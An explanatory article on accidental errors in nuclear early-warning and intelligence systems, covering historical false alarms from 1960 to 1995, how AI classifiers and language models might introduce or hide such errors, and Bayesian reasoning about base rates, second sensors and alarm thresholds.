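# Accidental errors in AI-driven early-warning and intelligence systems

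## What early-warning and intelligence systems do, and where AI is used

Early-warning systems detect a possible attack, especially a missile attack, and assess it in time for leaders to respond. Intelligence systems work more slowly and use a wider range of material, such as photographs, intercepted signals, documents and informants' reports. Both now collect more data than their staffs can read, and armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the sorting, combining and reporting. An accidental error in such a system is an unintentional mistake by a machine or by a person working with one, as opposed to an error planted by an enemy. Such errors matter because the people who must act on a warning may be unable to tell a false one from a real one.

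Turning information about the outside world into an order takes six steps. First, a sensor or a human source supplies raw data. Second, software or an analyst detects something that stands out from the background, such as a hot spot, a new vehicle or an odd message. The third step is to combine the detection with other data, which is called sensor fusion when software merges several sensors or sources into one assessment. The fourth is to judge what was detected and whether it threatens anyone. The fifth is to report that judgement up the chain of command, and in the sixth a commander or head of government decides what to do. A mistake can enter at any step and often persists through later ones, because the people involved in the last steps seldom look at the raw data themselves.

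A state detects attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of people, procedures and equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for the US Congress, some analysts count about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in US NC3.

### A missile warning and an intelligence report

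When a state launches a ballistic missile towards the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of its rocket motor and relay the signal to the ground, where software searches it for signs of a launch. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the system automatically generates an alert if the object's heat or path exceeds a preset threshold. They add that an American alert requires a second, independent system to detect the object as well. This practice is usually called dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service describes as drawing on two independent sources "using different physical principles", such as infrared and radar. A ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it climbs above the horizon, so confirmation arrives some time after the satellites first detect the heat.

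Crews at the sensor sites report to missile warning centers and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. Under a directive of the U.S. Space Force (2022), those centers pass threat assessments to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Canadian prime minister, among others. Software calculates where and when each missile will land, but people still judge what the launch means. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the NORAD director called sensor sites around the world during the Cold War while the Pentagon opened a conference line. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. Crews routinely followed this procedure for foreign launches that threatened nobody.

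If the launch looks like an attack, the President joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior military commanders, who, according to the Congressional Research Service, present their assessment and the options. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine closer to the coast perhaps half that. Identifying the attack and transmitting an order use up much of this time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) cites analysts' estimate that the President would therefore have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, if retaliation is to begin before the missiles land.

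An intelligence report goes through the same steps more slowly. In an invented example, a satellite photographs a naval base on Monday, and software marks several berths as newly empty. An analyst checks the picture, looks up the calendar of known exercises and asks colleagues for intercepted radio traffic. On Tuesday an intercept mentions unusual fuel deliveries. The team weighs two explanations, an exercise and preparation for war, drafts a judgement with a stated level of confidence, and asks other analysts to challenge it. On Thursday a minister reads a one-page version. The slower pace leaves time to correct a mistake, but also time for a wrong sentence to spread from one document to the next. The evidence is also more ambiguous than in missile warning, because empty berths fit many intentions, while a rocket's heat and ballistic path narrow the possibilities a great deal.

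If the minister's page concludes, days to months ahead, that an adversary is preparing to attack, it is a strategic warning. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the American nuclear forces, used the term more broadly in a 2011 instruction, defining it as notice that hostilities may be imminent, received "minutes, hours, days, or longer" beforehand. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, objects that this definition combines two ideas: detecting missiles in flight and reading mostly non-technical signs over hours and days. Saltini and colleagues likewise use "strategic warning" for the detection of a nuclear attack. It is better to use "early warning" for detecting an attack and "strategic warning" for the slower judgement, because a week allows for checks that cannot be done in ten minutes.

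### False alarms and missed attacks

Either path can produce a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack or threat that does not exist, or a missed attack, which is a real attack or threat that the system fails to report. For crews who send out warnings of regional missile launches, STRATCOM used the term "false report" for releasing an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria, and "mission failure" for failing to release one that occurred and met the criteria.

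Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed detections, and vice versa. Suppose software scores every infrared flash from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles a missile launch. Real launches score between 50 and 100, and glints of sunlight score between 0 and 70. If an operator sets the alarm to sound at 71 or above, sunlight never triggers it, but the system misses every launch that scores 70 or less. If the operator lowers the threshold to 50, the system catches every launch but also raises an alarm for every glint that scores 50 or more. No setting removes both errors because the two ranges overlap. Better information can reduce the overlap, whether it comes from a sharper sensor, a second sensor of another kind, or software that finds a difference the old score ignored.

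STRATCOM's instruction states that the balance between performing the warning mission and limiting anomalous reports can be adjusted, but that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The balance differs by user. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders adopted "assured" warning, which puts a fast report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result. Troops who take shelter because of a false report lose a few minutes. For an attack on North America, the instruction leaves "little room for error".

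Regional and strategic warning nevertheless share infrared satellites and a ground station, so Hayes expects a fault in that equipment to affect both. The instruction also requires an operator in the regional system to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, which guards against slips. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one, so the safeguard can be removed when people are most ready to believe an attack is under way. STRATCOM may have replaced these procedures since 2011, but it still has to choose between releasing reports quickly and guarding against slips.

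A false alarm does little harm until somebody acts on it. In a June 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguished three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state does not anticipate that its action will lead to escalation, probably because the action crosses a rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. The same false alarm can lead to inadvertent or accidental escalation. A commander who responds by firing at a nonexistent attacker has escalated accidentally. A government that responds by putting its bombers on alert, without foreseeing that its rival will take this as preparation to strike, has escalated inadvertently.

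### Three kinds of AI

Early-warning systems were automated long before they used machine learning. In the late 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that matched radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed interceptors towards them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) classes it as artificial intelligence by the standards of its day. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts this sort of software, which follows rules written by programmers, with neural networks, which pick up patterns from data. Rules-based systems give consistent, reproducible answers, whereas it is hard to work out how a neural network reached an answer, and it may not give the same one again.

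Classifiers are the AI components closest to the sensor. A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to assign an input to a category, such as "missile" or "not missile", or "ship" or "rock". Its typical mistake is to choose the wrong category, often for an input unlike any of its examples.

At a later stage, software combines data from different sources. For instance, it determines whether a satellite's hot spot and a radar's track belong to the same object, and it may also rank threats or suggest a response. This software can link unrelated data, or count one piece of evidence twice because it arrived by two routes.

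Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can summarise intercepts, answer an analyst's questions and draft reports. They can also produce hallucinations, which are statements that the sources do not support, in the same confident prose as the rest of the text. A false sentence in a finished report may reach a decision-maker as the conclusion, whereas a wrong label from a classifier is one of many items that an analyst weighs.

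### What states are known to use

For the United States, we can distinguish, at least roughly, between what the armed forces operate, what they have asked industry to build, and what outsiders assume they are doing. Much writing on this subject does not separate the three.

The American early-warning system is heavily automated. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that merge sensor feeds to assess threats, and command-center software that lays out options for leaders. None of this necessarily involves machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. Newer AI is clearly in use outside the nuclear forces, where the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability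 in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some projects continue, including AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

Other American projects are still plans or products in development. Northrop Grumman, an arms manufacturer, was writing machine-learning software in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked industry in September 2026 for software to fuse data on space and missile threats. Senior officers want AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising how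 NC3 collects and processes data, and that people would make the final decision on nuclear use.

Claims that go beyond this rest on inference. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already entering NC3, and they say that secrecy forced them to piece this together from indirect evidence. Part of that evidence is that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories. But as Saltini and colleagues describe it, this work lets cleared researchers test models on research problems and lets officials evaluate what a model can do in the nuclear domain, which is very different from using a model in a warning center.

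Russia and China disclose less. McDonnell and colleagues found in 2023 that Russia was developing AI for early warning, command systems, and air and missile defence, adding to automation that dates back to the early nuclear age. Russian military writers insist on keeping a human in the loop, but questions remain about Perimetr, a retaliatory system that reportedly allows some automated operation. China's government adopted a plan in 2017 to move AI quickly into defence, which shows intent but isn't evidence of any particular warning system. Saltini and colleagues argue that China can add new technology faster because it has less Cold War hardware to refit, though this is also an inference from circumstances. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the pledge doesn't prevent AI from being used to prepare the information those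 humans read.

All nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, according to SIPRI, and the documented uses are mostly in conventional war. Israel has used a system called Lavender to identify targets. Messmer cites reports that it made many errors and that its operators lacked the time to check its recommendations. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. She argues that it could affect how leaders interpret a nuclear warning without ever entering the nuclear command system. Intelligence work outside that system can matter between nuclear powers. The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, refers to a 2026 case over a report about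 a Chinese ship.

### Whether AI makes warning safer

Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, and AI might help catch such errors. Agahi suggests that it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or notice a failing sensor's odd readings before anyone mistakes them for missiles. AI could also detect a real attack sooner. If it distinguishes missiles from sunlight better than the old rules did, it would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Messmer thinks AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

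She also sees how it could go wrong. Nuclear crises are rare, so there is little data from which a model could learn what one looks like. A system that learned from peacetime or from other crises may misread the signals in a nuclear crisis, and its operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI worry as much about the operators as about the software, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, especially when they cannot follow its reasoning. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who are supposed to authenticate it.

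AI's effect on nuclear risk depends partly on who gets the time it saves. McDonnell and colleagues say that AI could reduce the risk by giving leaders longer to decide, or increase it by giving them less time. If software confirms a launch two minutes earlier, a president has two more minutes to doubt it. But if the staff then expect an answer two minutes earlier, or the other side's forces have also sped up, the president loses those minutes and the chance to use them to find the software's mistake.

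## False alarms in missile warning since 1960, and what exposed them

Most of the public evidence on how people handle a mistaken missile warning comes from five episodes between 1960 and 1995, and a different part of the system failed in each. The American records are far better than the Soviet and Russian ones. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available and that the information comes mainly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

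The conference calls that an American false alarm set off show how far up the chain of command it went. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the alarms of 1980, describes three levels. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the President, but nobody had convened one by the time of the report.

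### The rising moon, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported missiles coming from the direction of the Soviet Union. It was picking up echoes from the moon, which was rising over Norway. The radar calculated distance from the time a pulse took to return. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back, and by then the radar had sent many more. The computer matched the late echoes to more recent pulses, so it placed their source a few thousand miles away.

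The warning reached NORAD's headquarters, where, by the usual account, officers doubted it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and Moscow was unlikely to attack a country while its own leader was there. No sensor could have supplied that fact. The episode is thinly documented, and how long the alarm lasted is uncertain. Alan Phillips's list of Cold War accidents, *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, gives it as an example of a general rule that new systems produce more false alarms, as the Thule radar had been working for only a few days.

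### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be replicated.

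The simulation was meant to look like an attack, so the officers had little reason to doubt their screens. Evidence against an attack came from the radar sites, which told the warning center that they saw no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also made people sceptical. The alarm still escalated to a threat assessment conference, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command aircraft took off.

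In the usual account, NORAD dismissed the alarm in six to eight minutes. According to a headline on the Archive's site, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to square with the reports from the radar sites, and the word "no" may be missing before "attack".

The best-known story about that night is also uncertain. According to Inter Press Service, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from calling President Carter to recommend retaliation when he heard that the alarm was false. The number does not match the 1,400 in the records. The date is also in doubt, because *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) connects the 3 a.m. call with the following June.

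NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software, so that test data would no longer run on the computers that produced real warnings. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), notes the change.

### A faulty chip, 1980

The alarms of June 1980 are the most fully documented, and people continued with a procedure during them even after deciding that the warning was false. Podvig reconstructed the sequence from declassified documents, which disagree in places. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

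According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD about the display and learned that NORAD had no sign of any launch. No other account mentions that call. NORAD declared an all-clear at 2:28, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon after, a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

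The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2:39, and NORAD assessed the information as false a minute later. But at 2:49 the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous" and sees no good reason for either conference.

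Air Force staff told the senators' investigators that every command post had rejected the data within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the number of missiles reported did not build up as it would in a real attack, and different command posts received reports of different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check what the sensors had detected because satellites and coastal radars sent them data directly, in addition to the processed data from NORAD. The false missiles appeared only in the NORAD data.

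The cause was a single faulty integrated circuit in NORAD's communications equipment. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because the error arose after its computers finished their analysis, and it had no display of what it was sending out. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain every reading. On 28 May, for instance, a screen at the Pentagon's alternate command post briefly showed 9,000 missiles, while SAC's showed 2,020 for six seconds. NORAD began to investigate that episode, but nobody called a conference about it.

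To find the fault, NORAD ran the system in its 3 June configuration, and the error recurred on 6 June. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, although Hart and Goldwater record that NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the false data. NORAD formally reported no threat in under four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going until 17 minutes after the first false display.

How dangerous this was depends on whether one counts only moves towards a launch or also premature alerts. No one moved towards a launch, but crews started the engines of nuclear bombers because of data from one line, although the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken only reversible steps. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that he considered the situation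 "very serious", and GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO blamed a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test message and added a display of outgoing warnings, and SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. GAO put the cost of the repairs, including the new test site, at more than $16 million.

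### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites reported a missile launched from the United States, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that received the data. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and Soviet intelligence was running RYaN, a programme that looked for signs of a Western surprise attack.

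Oko's satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds towards the sensor. The software wrongly classified the bright spots as rocket exhaust.

Petrov decided after about five minutes that the alarm was probably false. He told the Washington Post that he had learned to expect an overwhelming American first strike and that "only five missiles" made no sense, as quoted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Podvig writes that Petrov also checked for visual confirmation of a launch before reporting to the higher command center that the alarm was false. Ground radars showed nothing either, but a real missile would still have been below their horizon in the first minutes.

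Petrov also had an unusual reason to distrust the computer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. An officer less familiar with Oko might have trusted it more.

Podvig describes a Soviet launch procedure in which Petrov's report was one input and several more people were involved. The General Staff would first have had to validate the alarm and set up a conference call among the political and military leaders. If the leaders agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself an order. They then expected to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The popular claim that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war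 assumes instead that the Soviet Union would have fired as soon as its sensors reported an attack.

This weakens the popular story but does not make the alarm harmless. Podvig accepts that such an alarm could have started the chain and notes that the threshold for a preliminary command was not prohibitively high. Moving Soviet forces one step closer to launching would have been dangerous in itself during that tense autumn. The evidence supports the view that Petrov stopped a mistake before it reached the people who controlled nuclear weapons.

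### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar correctly detected a large rocket climbing in stages, much like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice, which would have explained the detection, did not reach the radar crew.

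Petrov's reasoning would have been less useful here, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single missile exploded at high altitude to blind their radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended within minutes, after further tracking showed the rocket flying away from Russia.

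Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, treat the 1995 alarm as roughly equal to an American missile attack conference in which the leaders decided not to retaliate. They put the 1983 alarm one level lower. The 1995 alarm is the only one of the five known to have reached a head of state while it was going on. In some retellings, Yeltsin was woken in the middle of the night, but it was already morning in Moscow. In the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, the leaders' terminals transmitted the preliminary command and a launch needed a separate order, so using the briefcase did not mean preparing to fire.

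The United States had also misjudged real objects. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands involved a real missile launch whose range of possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House military aide's memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Each event led to a threat assessment conference.

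### How many false alarms there were

The famous cases are a tiny share of the events that warning crews had to assess. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that American systems produced 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. Their source is a 1986 issue of *The Defense Monitor*, a newsletter of the Center for Defense Information, and they do not define "moderately serious".

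The number almost certainly comes from NORAD's own count of conferences. Marsh, a US Navy officer, published the counts up to 1983 in a master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985).

| Year | Display conferences, routine | Display conferences, possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
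| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The possible threats add up to 999, so a total of 1,152 would require 153 more in 1984, which is plausible. If this is the right source, a "moderately serious false alarm" was any detection that led duty officers to confer about a possible threat to North America. The rate also rose steeply, from less than one a week in 1977 to about five a week in 1983, which the average doesn't show.

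NORAD did not call these events false alarms, a term it kept for displays of missiles heading for defended territory when there were none. Marsh counts only six false alarms in the whole period, one for each threat assessment conference, but that count is not quite right because the March 1980 conference concerned missiles that existed. Many of the other events were Soviet test launches that the sensors had detected correctly. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not show that the equipment was getting worse.

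The conference counts also omit some errors. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, and nobody kept a record of it before June 1980. The false report of 9,000 missiles on 28 May 1980 did not lead to a conference. Marsh wrote in March 1985 that there had been no false alarms since 1980, but six months later GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring.

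Estimates of the danger vary enormously with what one counts. Marsh assumed that the United States would launch only if infrared satellites and radar both reported an attack. Assuming one false alarm a year and treating alarms as independent, she calculated a probability of 0.000051 that a second would follow within 27 minutes of the first, or one such coincidence in about 19,500 years. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD's data, but assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning in a crisis. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis.

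Neither figure is very reliable. Marsh's assumes that false reports occur independently, but a shared component or cause can produce two at once. It also describes calm conditions. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false sensor report might be enough to produce high confidence. The estimate by Wallace and colleagues may overstate the risk, because it assumes that leaders would act on a warning, and the people in these five cases mostly hesitated.

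### What carries over to AI

None of the five alarms involved machine learning, so they give no estimate of how often a learned system would err. They are also a skewed sample, because people caught all five and later made them public. Still, AI systems can fail in some of the same ways. The designers had not prepared for moonrise over Norway or sunlight on high clouds, and a classifier can likewise fail on an input unlike its training examples. The Russian radar crew was misled because it had not received a notice, and an AI system without that notice would be misled as easily.

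AI-driven warning systems may make it harder to find the kind of evidence that exposed these errors. In 1980 the missile counts fluctuated, and one screen showed missiles as having already landed in the United States, where nothing had exploded. Software trained to produce a coherent assessment might remove such inconsistencies, making a false alarm look more like the convincing simulation of 1979. Podvig asks what would have happened if SAC's officers had been looking at an assessment generated by a sophisticated algorithm instead of a row of digits. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached its answer.

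Podvig also doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much. The officers of June 1980 had direct sensor data showing no attack, but they still gave weight to random numbers because their checklists covered how to respond to a warning and not what to do if they disbelieved it. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether the technology is old or new. His argument is persuasive about the conferences and the bomber crews, but less so about repairs. Engineers could trace the 1980 fault to one chip because the fault recurred when they ran the system the same way, whereas a neural network's mistake may have no single faulty part to replace.

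## Why most warnings of a rare event are false

In all five of those episodes, the people who doubted the warning were right. They had specific reasons for doubt, such as a radar site that detected nothing, and a general one. Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system will usually produce more false alarms than real ones. Better software can lower the error rates, but it doesn't change how rare attacks are.

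### The chance that an alarm is real

Three numbers determine how far to believe an alarm. The base rate, p, is how often an attack occurs among all the cases the system examines. The detection rate, d, is the share of real attacks that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Out of all cases, then, a fraction p·d are attacks that trigger the alarm, and a fraction (1 − p)·f are harmless events that trigger it. To get the chance that an alarm is real, divide the first fraction by the sum of the two:

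P(attack given alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

This is a form of Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

In an invented example, one case in a million is an attack, the sensor detects 99% of attacks, and one harmless case in 10,000 sets off a false alarm. A billion cases would include 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, even though it raises no alarm in 99.99% of harmless cases.

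The false-alarm rate f is different from the share of alarms that are false. In this example, f is 0.01%, but an alarm is 99% likely to be false. An operator can easily confuse the two and conclude that an alarm is 99.99% certain to be real. A classifier's confidence score can also be misleadingly high if attacks were much more common in its training data than in the world.

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the sensor caught all 1,000 attacks, the share of real alarms would still be about 1%. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the base rate, here one in a million. Machine learning could do the most good by lowering the false-alarm rate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, notes that some scholars expect AI to make early warning more accurate and timely, which would give leaders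 longer to consider a response. If a better classifier cut false alarms a hundredfold and still caught 99% of attacks, about half of its alarms would be real.

Showing that a classifier is that good would take a lot of testing. If it raised no false alarms in three million harmless cases, its developers could say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below about one in a million, provided those cases resembled the ones it would process in service. The detection rate is harder to establish, because nobody has a set of real nuclear attacks to test on, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

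### What a second sensor adds

Armed forces usually deal with this problem by seeking confirmation from a second sensor. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and the two err independently, both will raise a false alarm in only one harmless case in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000), and an alarm on both is real about 99% of the time. But if a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, both will raise a false alarm in one harmless case in 100,000, and only about 9% of joint alarms are real.

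The table shows what happens in a billion cases, 1,000 of which are attacks.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Both sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Either sensor, independent errors | nearly 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

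Requiring both sensors to raise an alarm means missing ten more attacks, which is a small loss compared with the reduction in false alarms if the sensors' errors are independent. But if just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms also appears on the second, a joint alarm is about as likely to be false as real.

Dual phenomenology is meant to keep the errors independent by using sensors that detect different physical effects. The sunlit clouds of 1983 looked like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but they would not have produced the track of a climbing missile on radar. The moon produced radar echoes at Thule in 1960, but it had no hot exhaust plume for an infrared sensor to detect. Some events can still mislead both sensors, such as a rocket body falling out of orbit, which radar can track and which glows with heat.

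Running both feeds through one AI model can create shared errors that the sensors do not have. A model trained on past launches learns that a radar track usually follows an infrared flash, so a false flash may make it more likely to classify a faint, ambiguous radar return as a missile track. If the training data included no falling rocket bodies, the model may label both the heat and the radar track from one as a missile. An ordinary software fault after the two feeds are combined, such as a wrong clock or a corrupted map, can also distort both. If the model reports only a single verdict, the officer who receives it can't see when the two sensors' readings conflict.

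Combining the data also lets software check whether the two sensors agree on where and when a missile took off and where it will land. Two unrelated errors would seldom match on all of that, and Marsh's definition of a double false alarm requires such a match. Designers can keep much of this benefit if separate programs first assess each sensor's data and a third program compares their conclusions. The programs would still share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

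Intelligence analysts face the same problem with sources. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes the analyst's task as working out the probability of an attack from pieces of information that vary in strength and are not all independent. She argues that a Bayesian analysis would account explicitly for the signals' reliability and their dependence on one another, but that agencies had no tradition of doing this. An analyst who counts two reports that trace back to one informant as separate evidence makes the same mistake as a crew that treats one fault on two screens as confirmation.

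### Where to set the threshold

Raising the alarm threshold also reduces false alarms, but it causes more attacks to be missed. Suppose designers raise the threshold on the single sensor until only one harmless case in a million triggers it, and the detection rate falls from 99% to 90%. In a billion cases, the sensor would then detect 900 attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms. Nearly half of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 100 attacks instead of ten.

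Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A commander minimises expected harm by acting whenever the probability that the alarm is real, times the harm from ignoring a real attack, exceeds the probability that it is false, times the harm from acting on a false alarm. If ignoring an attack would be a thousand times as harmful as taking an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of a real attack is above about 0.1%. An alarm that is 1% likely to be real therefore justifies calling the radar site or ordering people to take shelter, but falls far short of justifying a nuclear launch. One system can sensibly have several thresholds, with a low one for checks and a very high one for anything irreversible.

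*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) turns this reasoning into a model for an intelligence analyst who must decide when to alert a leader. In each period the analyst updates the probabilities of different threats, projects how the crisis may develop, and chooses between issuing one of several types of alert and waiting for more information. Every alert, even a correct one, has drawbacks such as lost training, and each response needs a minimum lead time. Waiting improves the evidence, but a correct warning that arrives too late counts as a missed attack.

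They applied the model to the weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were serious enough that they thought the calculation could have given leaders valuable information. They also found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which American analysts misinterpreted at the time. A system that records only detections would miss this kind of evidence. The model is more useful for showing which judgements matter than for automating them, because someone still has to supply the probabilities and decide how serious each error would be. It also assumes that the analyst and the leader would weigh the errors the same way.

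### How political tension changes the answer

The base rate of attack is higher during a war scare than in a quiet week, so the same alarm should be more believable then. If the chance of an attack in the invented example rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, an alarm from the same single sensor is about 91% likely to be real. The officers at NORAD in 1960 used this logic to doubt an alarm when they reasoned that Moscow would not attack while Khrushchev was in New York.

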